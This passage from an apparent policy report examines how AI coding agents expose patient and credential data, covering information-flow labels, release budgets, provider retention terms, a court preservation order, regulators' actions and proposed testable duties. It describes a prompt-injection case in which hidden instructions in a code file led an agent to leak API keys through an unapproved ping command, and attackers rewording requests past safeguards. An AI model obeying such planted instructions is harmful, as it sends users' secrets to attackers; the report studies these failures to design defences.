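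*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule instead of a person to decide what may be released. The system holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data, while it traces the steps that led to them. It releases an action only if the assigned task needs it and the target is authorised. The model cannot remove a label by giving an explanation. The default policy is stricter for protected data and blocks any path from it to an outside recipient, so the clinic's firm would have to write an exception for the date.

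Across four benchmarks of prompt injection, misuse of tools, risky code and harmful web tasks, SafeFlow reduced the average share of successful attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. Agents using it completed about 91% of legitimate tasks, compared with 95% without any defence. When attackers reworded their requests to get round safeguards, up to 32.3% of attacks succeeded. A fixed rule makes the final decision, but a language model assigns the initial labels and reconstructs the context, so its mistakes can lead to a wrong decision. The benchmarks tested for harmful actions, not for whether an agent sent more data than it needed. Because about one in eight attacks still succeeded on average, SafeFlow should not be the only protection for patient records.

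### A release policy for the patient file

The clinic's firm can do without a model's judgement for the date bug. Its policy could be:

1. The firm writes and reviews a script that reads only the date-of-birth column and finds the first value that the booking code cannot read. The agent may request a run but cannot edit the script or give it any options.
2. The script runs in a sandbox that can open the patient file but has no network access. It uses the last reviewed version of the booking code, because the agent may have changed the current one.
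3. The script checks that the value has at most eight digits, at most two separators and nothing else.
4. If the value passes, the developer sees it with the provider's name and approves or refuses the release. On approval, the firm labels a copy of that value {clinic, provider}. The patient file keeps its label {clinic}.
5. If the value fails, it stays on the machine, and the developer invents one with the same fault.
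6. The permission ends when the developer closes the bug report. A local log records the value, the recipient, the time and the person who approved it.

Step 3 cannot require a valid date, because the fault is that the date is invalid. The eight-digit limit stops other data typed in by mistake, such as a ten-digit phone number. The check will also stop some genuine cases, such as a date with the letter O in place of a zero. Step 5 handles those and takes a few minutes.

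If the value is `14/1985/03`, the provider receives those ten characters instead of 1,200 records. It does not receive the patient's name, booking number or position in the file. Many people share a date of birth, so this one would be hard to link to anyone by itself, but it becomes more revealing when combined with other facts. *SurrogateShield* cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of the US population. If another bug later led the firm to release the same patient's postcode and gender, each release might look harmless even though the two together could identify the patient.

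### How small releases add up

Suppose the firm also lets the agent ask yes-or-no questions about the file, such as whether the patient in row 12 was born before 1970. Each well-chosen question halves the number of possible birth dates, so 16 answers are enough to find the exact date among about 40,000. The agent could recover all 1,200 dates with at most 19,200 questions, which would take 96 days at 200 questions a day.

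A release budget limits the total. The firm gives each release a cost, c, and refuses any that would take the sum above a limit, B:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

A yes-or-no answer could count as 1 unit and a date as 16, since a date reveals about as much as 16 yes-or-no answers. With a budget of 50 units a month, the agent could obtain three dates and two yes-or-no answers. At that rate, rebuilding the column would take 384 months, or 32 years.

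A budget for the whole file does not protect each patient equally. An agent could use all 50 points on one person and learn 50 facts about their health. The firm therefore needs a second, lower limit for each patient, or a ban on questions that single someone out. It should keep the count outside the agent's control and add up releases across all sessions and developers, so that a new session does not start with a fresh budget.

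Xu and colleagues tested a more sophisticated budget, in which the cost of a release depends on what the system has already revealed. A repeated fact costs little, while one that completes a picture costs more. The costs come from a risk estimate on the system's own scale, so another firm could not copy the numbers, but the trade-off is informative:

| Budget | Tasks completed | Attacker's largest gain, in percentage points | Runs in which the system declined to answer |
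|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 | 24.6% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 | 4.7% |

Raising the budget from 1.0 to 2.0 increased leakage but not the number of tasks completed. A firm could look for the point where this happens in its own work by testing the tool on a set of old bugs, with invented records, under several budgets.

A monthly total may also be too slow to stop a burst of releases. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed agents for up to 20 turns in 970 runs and recorded 311 first disclosures of a protected value, 188 of which came in turns 1 to 3. The clinic's firm should therefore also limit each bug report to one date and have a developer review any request for a second.

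## What providers keep and how regulators treat it

After the clinic's firm releases a date, or an agent sends the whole patient file by mistake, the firm's controls no longer apply to the provider's copy. The provider's terms then determine how long the copy is kept, who may read it and whether the provider may train on it.

### Terms for each type of account

A developer can run the same coding agent on a personal subscription, a business plan or an API key, which gives programs pay-as-you-go access to the model. The type of account often matters more than the choice of company for how the data is used. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, the company may train on Codex conversations from personal Plus and Pro plans unless the user turns this off, but it excludes business plans and the API by default. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code.

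Google's terms for Gemini in Android Studio, its editor for Android apps, are looser. Under the *Gemini Privacy Notice*, Google may keep prompts for up to 18 months, and human reviewers may read them. The deletion periods for ChatGPT below come from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and those for its API come from OpenAI's developer documentation.

| Account | How long the provider keeps content | Training by default | Source and date |
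|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, personal plan | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training | Depends on the user's setting | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Code, business plan or API key | 30 days | No | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus or Pro | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Yes, unless the user opts out | OpenAI, June 2025, and OpenAI, November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | A period that the customer's administrators set | No | OpenAI, June 2025, and OpenAI, November 2026 |
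| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | No | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Gemini in Android Studio | Up to 18 months | Yes | Google, January 2026 |

The 30-day periods in the table start at different times. On the API, the period starts when the provider receives the text. For a ChatGPT conversation, it starts when the user deletes the chat, so a patient's record that a developer sent in March and deleted in November could remain until December. Resending a file creates a new copy with its own period. If an agent sends the patient's file on 1 March and again on 25 March, the provider may have it until 24 April.

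Two Anthropic documents seem to conflict on how long the company keeps API data. *API and data retention*, as it stood on 4 December 2026, states that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a period of up to 30 days for ordinary API customers. The first document refers customers without a special arrangement to the general policy, so 30 days is the safer assumption.

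Opting out of training also may not cover all of a user's data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, an undated help page, describes a separate Codex setting for training on "full environments", which the ChatGPT opt-out does not change. If a developer who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. In Claude Code, the `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. Anthropic keeps transcripts that users share after the satisfaction survey for up to six months and commits not to train on them.

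Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, also undated, says the company keeps training material from personal accounts in "de-identified" form. De-identification may unlink a session from the developer's account, but the clinic would need to know whether it also removes patients' names from the session.

Terms can also lapse when a provider withdraws a product. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to personal accounts on 18 June 2026 and directed those users to its Antigravity products, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. A firm that had approved Gemini CLI for such accounts would have to assess Antigravity from scratch.

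xAI set out its terms for Grok Build in posts on X and issued no security notice, as The Hacker News reported in July 2026. According to those posts, use through an API key respects zero data retention, which leaves individual subscribers with the `/privacy` command. GitHub still keeps an index of customers' code, whereas Cursor stopped in 2026.

### Stored sessions

A business customer's records may be kept much longer than the standard 30 days. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. As of 4 December 2026, this system keeps transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on users' own machines for six years, unless the organisation has set a different fixed period. If the clinic's firm used the system and kept the default, a patient's record included in a December 2026 test run could still be there in December 2032.

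Anthropic does not capture local sessions under zero data retention, and it keeps them for 30 days if the customer has turned on its settings for the US health law HIPAA. OpenAI's Compliance API also includes Codex use on local machines.

An employer can have good reasons to keep such records, such as investigating a leak. But the firm chooses how long to keep them, so under the GDPR's storage-limitation rule it would have to explain why it needs to keep error messages containing patients' details for six years to fix booking software.

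Some API features also keep data with no fixed end date. OpenAI keeps stored conversations and uploaded files until the customer deletes them, though customers can set an expiry date for files. It keeps objects in its older Assistants API until 30 days after the customer deletes them. Anthropic stores the agent's state in its Claude Managed Agents service and likewise keeps sessions until the customer deletes them. If a program creates a stored conversation for each bug and never deletes any, the provider will keep a record of every bug.

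For a US clinic, the HIPAA arrangement matters more than any of these retention periods. Anthropic's arrangement covers much of the model API, including tools for shell commands and text editing that run on the customer's side, but not Claude Code. The clinic's supplier could build an agent from the covered parts, but it could not rely on this arrangement to send patient records through Claude Code, however briefly Anthropic kept them.

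### How zero data retention works

Suppose the clinic's firm has zero data retention and the agent runs the failing test, which prints one patient's record. This is what happens to the record:

1. The agent tool sends the whole context, exactly as it would under ordinary terms.
2. The model processes the text. To avoid repeating that work on the next turn, the servers may cache intermediate calculations. OpenAI can hold these in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory until the cache expires.
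3. Automated classifiers check the text for misuse.
4. The provider returns the reply and does not save the prompt or the reply. At OpenAI, a request's `store` option counts as false even if the customer's program sets it to true.
5. The agent tool adds the reply to its own history on the developer's machine and sends everything again in the next model turn.

The provider can still keep several things. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. If metrics logging is on in Claude Code, Anthropic may also keep usage statistics. Other exceptions involve the content itself:

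| What may remain | How long | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| A session that Anthropic's safety systems flag | Up to 2 years | Anthropic, or a court |
| An image that OpenAI's classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse | As long as review and reporting require | OpenAI's reviewers and the authorities |
| A file in either company's file storage | Until deletion or expiry | The provider, the customer or a court |
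| Data sent to another company's MCP server | That company's own period | That company, or a court |
| Claude Code's transcript on the developer's disk | 30 days by default | Anyone who can read the disk |

If a customer uses a feature that its zero-retention agreement excludes, the provider can keep the data without any warning. Anthropic's batch service, for example, keeps data for 29 days, and its hosted code execution keeps data for up to 30. Anthropic generally does not block these features under its standard zero-retention agreement, so a firm has to block them itself, perhaps in the gateway that handles its model traffic. Under Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement, by contrast, a request that uses an excluded feature usually fails with an error.

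Eligibility also depends on the account. Anthropic's agreement covers Claude Code when a developer uses an API key from an organisation that has the agreement, and Claude Enterprise has a separate version. Personal plans never qualify. The agreement does not automatically extend to a second organisation that the firm opens under the same account.

Zero data retention therefore shortens the time that data is at risk on the provider's side. If someone breaks into the provider's storage next month, or a court orders the provider to hand over stored data, the patient's record should no longer be there. But the agent still sends as much data as before. If its search returns 1,200 patient records, all 1,200 reach the provider's servers in readable form.

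### Why providers want to keep data

During 2026, zero data retention became harder to get for the most capable models. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for what it calls Covered Models, beginning with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the latest additions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with a date of 9 November. The rule also applies on other companies' cloud platforms, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

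If a customer has zero data retention and a developer selects a Covered Model, the request fails until someone turns on retention for that workspace and accepts the terms, so the customer cannot lose zero data retention by accident. Other workspaces keep their existing arrangement, so the clinic's firm could use a Covered Model in a workspace for source code and an older model wherever patient data might appear.

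Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that no single request reveals. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, or spread espionage or extortion across many sessions that each look innocent. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that retention also benefits customers directly, because stolen credentials are hard to spot unless the company can compare activity over time.

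By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI noted that other providers' retention rules conflicted with many customers' obligations, and promised to keep offering zero data retention. But in its documentation of 23 November, it reserves the right to withdraw this option from specific customers for particular models, after written notice. Depending on the arrangement, OpenAI would then keep either content flagged by its classifiers, which its staff could review, or encrypted logs, which they could review only if the law required it. A firm should therefore check the terms for the model it uses as well as for its account.

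Under the GDPR, these reasons have to justify both keeping the data and how long it is kept. Detecting misuse across sessions does require keeping some data, but the justification for the length of time is less clear. Anthropic explains why it needs to see more than one request at a time, but not why it needs 30 days instead of 10. The two-year limit for flagged sessions is harder to assess because an automated system can flag legitimate work, plausibly including a developer testing the clinic's login page for weaknesses.

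Both companies have also designed monitoring systems that weaken the case for holding the content themselves. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, where automated systems analyse a rolling window of it and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic designed this with more than 100 customers and planned to make it broadly available in autumn 2026. In the meantime, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. If these systems detect misuse as well as the older ones do, providers will find it hard to argue that they need their own readable copy. Smaller firms may not qualify, though, and the data still exists, so the clinic's firm would have to secure and delete it.

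Resuming a session is a weaker reason for a provider to keep data from a local agent. Claude Code stores its history on the user's disk, and Codex resends the history with each request, so neither needs the provider to keep a copy to continue a job. An agent that runs on the provider's servers needs stored state, but only until the job is finished. A retention period of "until the customer deletes it" has no such limit, and a controller that never deletes anything would have trouble defending the continued storage.

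Training serves the provider's purposes, and storing the data for five years does not help fix the clinic's bug. If a user turns training off, Anthropic stops using that user's sessions in future training, but it does not remove them from training runs in progress or from models it has already trained.

### A court order that suspended deletion

Every retention period in the table has an exception for legal requirements, and a copyright case showed how much that exception can cover. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organisations joined. The publishers wanted OpenAI's output logs, which record what ChatGPT wrote, as evidence that it reproduced their work.

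In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to make OpenAI preserve all of these logs, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May the judge ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether because of a user's request or because of "numerous privacy laws and regulations" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

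According to OpenAI, this affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, and the court confirmed the Enterprise exemption on 27 May. Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve. A developer who ran a coding agent on an ordinary OpenAI API key that summer would presumably have been affected, and a 30-day retention limit in the firm's records would have been wrong.

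The order lasted about four and a half months. Both sides agreed to end it, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made 26 September the last day. It did not free everything:

- OpenAI had to go on holding the logs that it had already set aside.
- It no longer had to hold those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.
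- It had to keep preserving new logs from accounts linked to almost 90 listed websites, wherever the users were.

OpenAI said on 22 October 2025 that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025. Only a small legal and security team could open it, and nobody had given it to the publishers. The period probably starts in April because chats that users deleted that month were still within the 30-day retention period when the order arrived.

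For European firms, the order also exposed a conflict between US and EU law. Under the GDPR, a "legal obligation" that justifies processing has to come from EU or member-state law. A US order does not qualify by itself, so OpenAI would have needed another legal basis for keeping European users' deleted chats. The October agreement removed most of the problem for the future, but by then OpenAI had stored European users' chats for months.

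In March 2026 the same judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). As of 2 November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Material that a provider stores can therefore become evidence in a dispute unrelated to the customer who sent it.

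A firm whose privacy notice says "deleted after 30 days" should add that a court can extend the period. The firm should also require the provider to tell it promptly if that happens, where the law allows. It is more effective to leave no data on the provider's servers, since a court could order the provider to preserve whatever is there.

### Spanish advice on logs

An organisation also needs its own records of what the agent sent, since it cannot investigate a leak or answer a patient's request without them. In its February 2026 guide, Spain's AEPD reconciles these records with minimisation by separating two kinds of log.

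The first log belongs to a component that several kinds of processing share, such as the model. The AEPD advises a "no log" or zero-data-retention policy for it. The component should record the origin and type of each request, but not the prompt or the reply. The second log is specific to each kind of processing and can include content. The controller decides what it contains and how long to keep it. At the clinic, the provider would record that the firm's account made a request at 10:14, and the firm's own debugging log would record that the request contained one date of birth.

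Without the separation, one provider's log could combine the clinic's bug reports with the same firm's payroll queries and customer emails. Anyone who obtained that log would learn far more than any single task required.

The AEPD also advises controllers to set a strict retention period for each category of data in each component, with a procedure for deleting the data, but it does not suggest a number of days. The clinic's firm might keep file contents and command output for as long as the bug is open, the record of which files the agent sent for a year, and the approval record for as long as a patient could bring a claim. These periods are only illustrations, and the firm would have to justify each one.

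An agent's long-term memory needs the same treatment, because it can carry a patient's details from one task into the next. The AEPD's suggestions include letting users turn this memory off, expiring unused entries, and searching it for credentials the agent no longer needs. Turning memory off has to be an actual setting, which the guide distinguishes from a prompt telling the agent to disregard what it has stored.

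Elsewhere, the guide recommends logging the information each reasoning step processes, the sources it reads and the services it uses, so that data can be traced. A firm that followed this literally would create a second copy of the patient file in its logs. It could instead log the file's path, the number of records sent and a keyed fingerprint of the content. The fingerprint would let the firm check later whether a particular text had left the machine, without storing the text itself.

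### Ireland's action on training

Regulators have recently paid more attention to training than to retention. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced the results of several weeks of talks with unnamed global technology companies for which Ireland is the lead EU regulator.

Several of the companies had planned to train models on data that agents or similar tools extract from private messages, but have now committed not to. The DPC considers such training incompatible with the GDPR and a serious intrusion on both users and the people who write to them. It will take further regulatory action if necessary.

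Some companies also gave commitments on special category data, the GDPR's term for health and other sensitive data. The DPC says companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", and the talks are continuing.

How much of this would help the clinic's patients depends on which commitment applies:

| What the agent reads | Commitment on private communications | Commitment on special category data |
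|---|---|---|
| A patient's email to the clinic, through a connected mailbox | Applies | May apply, if it mentions health |
| The file of 1,200 patient records | Probably does not apply, as it is not a communication | May apply |
| Source code and `.env` | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The DPC's statement covers only the use of personal data for training models. Even where a commitment applies, an agent can still read the mailbox or the patient file, send the contents to its provider and leave them there for 30 days. The commitments also apply only to the companies that gave them. Since those companies are unnamed, the clinic's firm cannot tell whether its own provider made either commitment, and it should ask the provider in writing.

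A similar intervention became public in November. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relayed a POLITICO report, the DPC asked X to stop training models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this training.

X's promise is narrow. It is a suspension, not a permanent ban, and the EconoTimes account of it concerns information about third parties, without specifying whether that includes files or only messages. The account also does not mention deleting the information X had already collected or addressing the models X had already trained on it. The suspension concerns Grok Bot, a separate product from xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, so it does not resolve any questions about the repositories that Grok Build uploaded.

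It is unclear whether X is one of the companies in the December statement. The DPC described companies that had planned to train on private messages, whereas X had reportedly already used the Grok Bot material. A commitment is more useful if obtained before training starts, because nobody has yet shown a practical way to remove one person's messages from a trained model.

### Evidence that a provider has deleted data

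Musk promised to delete everything that Grok Build had uploaded, and Z.ai said the same of ZCode. To assess such a claim, a customer has to know what the provider held. The uploaded file is only the start. There may be backups, safety logs, caches, embeddings, copies with other companies and copies under a court order. Each kind of evidence covers some of these:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
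|---|---|---|
| A signed statement from the provider | The company can face penalties if the claim is false | Whether the claim is true |
| A request for the file now fails | The customer can no longer retrieve it | Backups, logs and copies elsewhere |
| An outside assessor inspects the storage | That location was empty on that date | Other locations, and when the deletion happened |
| A list of stored objects with a deletion record for each | When the provider deleted each object | Anything missing from the list |
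| The customer destroys the only encryption key | Nobody can read any copy made with that key | Copies that the provider made before encryption |

Z.ai's assessors provided the third kind of evidence. The fourth would be more useful to a customer, who could compare the provider's list of uploads with a record of what the tool had sent. If the clinic's firm had logged 14 uploads and the provider listed 11, the firm would know to ask about the other three.

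Destroying a key is the strongest deletion method because the customer does it, it also works on backups, and the customer does not have to trust the provider to find every copy. But the model has to read the text before anyone can encrypt it for storage, so the provider's servers briefly hold a version that the key does not protect. ZCode's encryption still required customers to trust the provider, because Z.ai held the only private key.

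Customers could check more if they held the stored data themselves, as the new safety arrangements from Anthropic and OpenAI allow. They could then delete the data and inspect the access records of their own cloud account, but they would still have to trust the provider that no other copy exists. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August 2026 that outsiders could not yet confirm that OpenAI's system finds patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them, which is a central part of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which makes the system easier to audit, but someone with access still has to do the audit.

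Claims about training are even harder to check. A tester could plant a canary (a unique random string) in a file, wait for a new model and see whether it can complete the string. If it can, the provider almost certainly trained on the file or a copy of it, but failure shows little, because models do not memorise most of their training data and the provider may have filtered out anything that looked like a password.

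The GDPR requires a processor's contract to let the customer carry out audits, a right the public doesn't have. A large customer may be able to use that right to inspect deletion records, but a small firm will more often get a general security report, which may not cover the system that held its files.

Even a court can struggle to establish what records a provider has. In July 2026 the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the judge to penalise it for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search its logs and training data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the motion relied on an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony, which the publishers said contradicted the company's earlier claims. These are one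 side's allegations, but the publishers were still arguing about which records existed after two and a half years, despite having lawyers, court orders and a budget in the tens of millions of dollars.

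## Which duties to impose and how to test them

Outsiders cannot easily check what a provider has deleted, so the easiest duties to enforce are those that apply earlier, to what leaves the user's machine. Secret injection, information-flow labels and declassification all work at that stage. A rule that required only one of them would leave exposed some data that another would protect.

### The three controls compared

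| | Secret injection | Labels | Declassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Credentials | Labelled files and anything derived from them | Single values taken from labelled data |
| Where it acts | When a program logs in | Before data goes to the model or another recipient | When someone asks to lift a label |
| Principle served | Security | Data minimisation, file by file | Data minimisation, item by item |
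| Cost to the task | Setting up a broker, then under a millisecond per request in one test | 8 to 10 percentage points fewer tasks completed in one test | A reviewed script and one approval per bug |
| What remains exposed at the clinic | Patient rows that the database returns | Files with the wrong label | The released date |

If the clinic's firm uses only secret injection, the staging password stays out of the context, but one search of the project still sends 1,200 patient records to the provider.

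If the firm uses only labels, the contents of `.env` stay on the machine, but the agent's commands can still read the password in that file and log in with it, because labels don't limit what a credential permits. Any test that reads `.env` also produces restricted output, a problem that a broker would avoid.

With both controls but no declassification, the model never gets the malformed date. A developer in a hurry may then paste the patient's whole record into the prompt.

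A retention limit reduces the damage when a control fails, though it doesn't prevent any of these exposures. If someone copies three patient records into an open test folder, the limit determines whether the provider still has them a year later.

### Who should owe each duty

A duty should fall on whoever can comply with it, which is rarely the user. The ICO doubts that members of the public could maintain controls on an agent without help, and expects suppliers to put good governance in place before the sale. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility to the user among the threats that agents pose. 虎嗅网 makes a similar point about developers, who click "agree" although their employers and customers bear the consequences of a leak.

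Regulators, researchers and journalists have proposed parts of the eight duties below. The tests and the choice of who bears each duty are this report's own suggestions. None of the duties falls on the individual user.

| Duty | Who should owe it | Does EU law already require it? | Control that meets it | Test result that shows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bulk upload by default | Tool maker | Probably | No upload until the user requests one | A canary from an unread file appears in the traffic |
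| Separate controls for sending, keeping and training | Tool maker for sending, provider for the others | In part | Three switches with one effect each | Uploads continue with sending switched off |
| Exclusions enforced outside the model | Tool maker to supply them, employer to set them | In part | Sandbox, deny rules and labels | A canary from an excluded file leaves by any route |
| Credentials kept out of the context | Employer, with the tool maker's support | In part | Secret injection | A planted password appears in a model turn |
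| Readable local record of what was sent | Tool maker | In part, from December 2027 | A log on the user's machine | A captured request has no entry in the log |
| No remote switching-on of uploads without notice | Tool maker and provider | Probably | A local setting that the server cannot override | A simulated server command starts an upload |
| Retention limits by purpose, with evidence of deletion | Provider, and employer for its own logs | Yes for personal data, but not the form of evidence | Expiry dates and deletion records | A logged upload has no deletion record |
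| Independent testing | Tool maker | No | Regular tests by an outsider who publishes the captures | The report is missing, out of date or impossible to reproduce |

### Uploads and the switches that control them

The best existing legal basis for a ban on bulk uploads is Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, the rule behind cookie banners. It lets a company access information stored on a user's device only with consent or when strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023), from the board of EU data-protection authorities (EDPB), interprets this rule broadly. On this reading, the rule covers any information, personal or not, protects companies as well as people, and applies when a company distributes software that then sends data from the device over a network.

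On this reading, the rule protects source code and keys, which the GDPR mostly does not. Sending the model a file it needs for the task is plausibly part of the service the user requested. Uploading a snapshot of the whole project is much harder to justify, especially if the user has told the agent not to open any files, as cereblab did. The tool maker would then need consent for the upload even if the repository contained no personal data.

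The guidelines do not bind courts and do not discuss coding agents or the exceptions to consent. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* reports that the board changed little in the final version of October 2024, and warns that this reading may have unintended consequences. For example, usage reporting that is on by default might need consent too.

The rule may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 EU governments agreed their position on the Commission's plan to simplify data-protection and privacy law. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to amend. The governments still have to negotiate the package, which also covers the ePrivacy Directive, with the European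 Parliament.

The AEPD proposes a similar duty for organisations that use agents. Where necessary, these organisations should require an express action by the user before "mass data shipments". The AEPD also suggests circuit breakers, which automatically stop an agent that attempts a mass exchange of information.

Both measures need a definition of "mass", and size is a poor criterion. cereblab's 47-file project produced an upload of about 152 KB, smaller than most of the model requests that Chaser Systems recorded from Claude Code. A better definition, suggested here, is any transfer of file contents that were neither returned by a tool call nor attached by a user. It would cover both a tiny project and a 12 GB one.

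Separate switches for sending, keeping and training on files would let users refuse each one. ZCode had two relevant settings, but neither stopped the upload. According to 虎嗅网, its privacy policy described only material that users submitted "through conversation", which does not include background snapshots. The GDPR does not require a switch for sending, but it does require consent to be specific, so a company that relies on consent cannot bundle unrelated purposes into one switch.

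The tool cannot work without sending model turns to the provider, so a sending switch should control only the optional routes: snapshots, remote indexing, usage reports and session sharing. A tester can run the same task under all eight combinations of the three on-off switches. Traffic on the optional routes should change only when the sending switch changes. Capturing traffic cannot test the other two switches, because they take effect on the provider's servers.

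Providers could override all these choices through remote settings. The AEPD advises organisations to know about every update to an agent system and decide when it goes live, partly to avoid new data processing and uncontrolled transfers abroad. But xAI changed what Grok Build uploaded without issuing an update. Claude Code also accepts remote settings. 虎嗅网 reports that after Anthropic accidentally published the tool's source code in March 2026, developers found that it checked for new settings every hour and that some of these could close the program or bypass permission prompts.

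Under the duty suggested here, a provider may turn uploads off remotely at any time, but may turn them on only after the user has seen a notice and agreed. A complete ban on remote switches would be a mistake, because xAI used such a switch to stop the uploads for users who never install updates.

To test whether the server can override the local upload setting, the tester turns uploads off locally and uses a proxy to alter the server's reply, for example by changing `trace_upload_enabled` from false to true. Any upload is a breach. If the program rejects altered replies, the maker would have to supply a test version that accepts them.

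From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) will require makers to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A user could then accept a security fix without also accepting a new upload feature. The requirement does not mention settings that a server changes.

### Exclusions and credentials

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports enforcing exclusions outside the model. It relies on complete mediation, a long-standing principle of computer security that every request to a protected resource must pass a check, with no route around it. Several components, such as a file sandbox and a network proxy, can share the checking as long as together they cover every route.

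In one of the paper's cases, a small gap in Claude Code's approval rules let an attacker obtain API keys. The tool required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Hidden instructions in a code file made the agent read the keys from `.env` and put them in the address that `ping` looked up, which sent them to the attacker's server. All eleven attacks that the paper analyses involved a failure to control where information went.

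A test of exclusions therefore needs several attempts on the same file. The tester plants a canary (a unique, traceable string) in an excluded file and has the agent open it directly, search the whole project, run a script that reads it, pass the job to a subagent, and look up an address that contains the canary. If the canary leaves the machine during any of these attempts, the tool or its configuration fails. A pass shows that the exclusion works, but not that the employer excluded the right files.

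The tool maker has to supply a file exclusion that works, because an employer cannot repair one that does not cover terminal commands. The employer has to choose which files to exclude. The GDPR already obliges controllers to secure personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to protect their products from unauthorised access. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the Act's product requirements only after a substantial modification, but coding agents change so often that this may not exempt them for long.

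Credentials are mainly the employer's responsibility, since the employer decides whether the staging password is in `.env` or in a broker. The AEPD recommends limiting the lifetime of agents' credentials and requiring authorisation before an agent uses a credential from its memory in a critical step. This report adds that tool makers should stop passing the user's whole environment to every command by default. This is feasible, since Kim and colleagues' Flowsh system clears inherited environment variables before it runs a command.

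The tester should run the clinic's task twice, once with the staging server working and once with it down, because a failed connection can print the password in an error message. The first run has to log in successfully, because otherwise a broken broker that never used the password would pass the test.

### Records, deletion and outside testing

虎嗅网 suggests that companies publish a declaration of what their tools send and keep a readable log of it on the user's machine. The AEPD similarly proposes checking that a system's internal and external data flows "are actually declared". A tester can then compare the maker's declaration, the local log and the captured traffic. Anything in the captured traffic that is missing from the declaration or the log is a breach.

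The Cyber Resilience Act comes close to requiring such a log. Products will have to record relevant internal activity, including access to data, and let the user opt out. The Act does not require the record to show what left the machine or to be readable by an ordinary user.

The log suggested here would record each transfer's time, destination, route, file paths and size, along with a keyed fingerprint of the content. For an encrypted archive, it would list every file inside. ferstar could work out what ZCode had packaged only because the program had left an unencrypted list of this kind on the disk.

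Users should be able to view the exact text of recent model turns, including whatever the tool adds, because a summary can miss some of what is sent. 虎嗅网 also reports that Claude Code detected users' proxy and gateway addresses and Chinese time zones, then returned the resulting classification to Anthropic through hidden characters in its instructions to the model. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this was a deliberate experiment against account abuse and the copying of Anthropic's models. A log of file names and sizes would not have revealed it. The exact text of model turns can contain patient data, so the tool should delete it after a short period that the user can change.

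The GDPR's storage-limitation rule already limits how long personal data can be kept. The Cyber Resilience Act adds that users must be able to remove all their data from a product permanently and easily. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang, 2025) found that the two laws overlap in data minimisation, traceability, erasure and security testing, so a company subject to both can combine some of the work.

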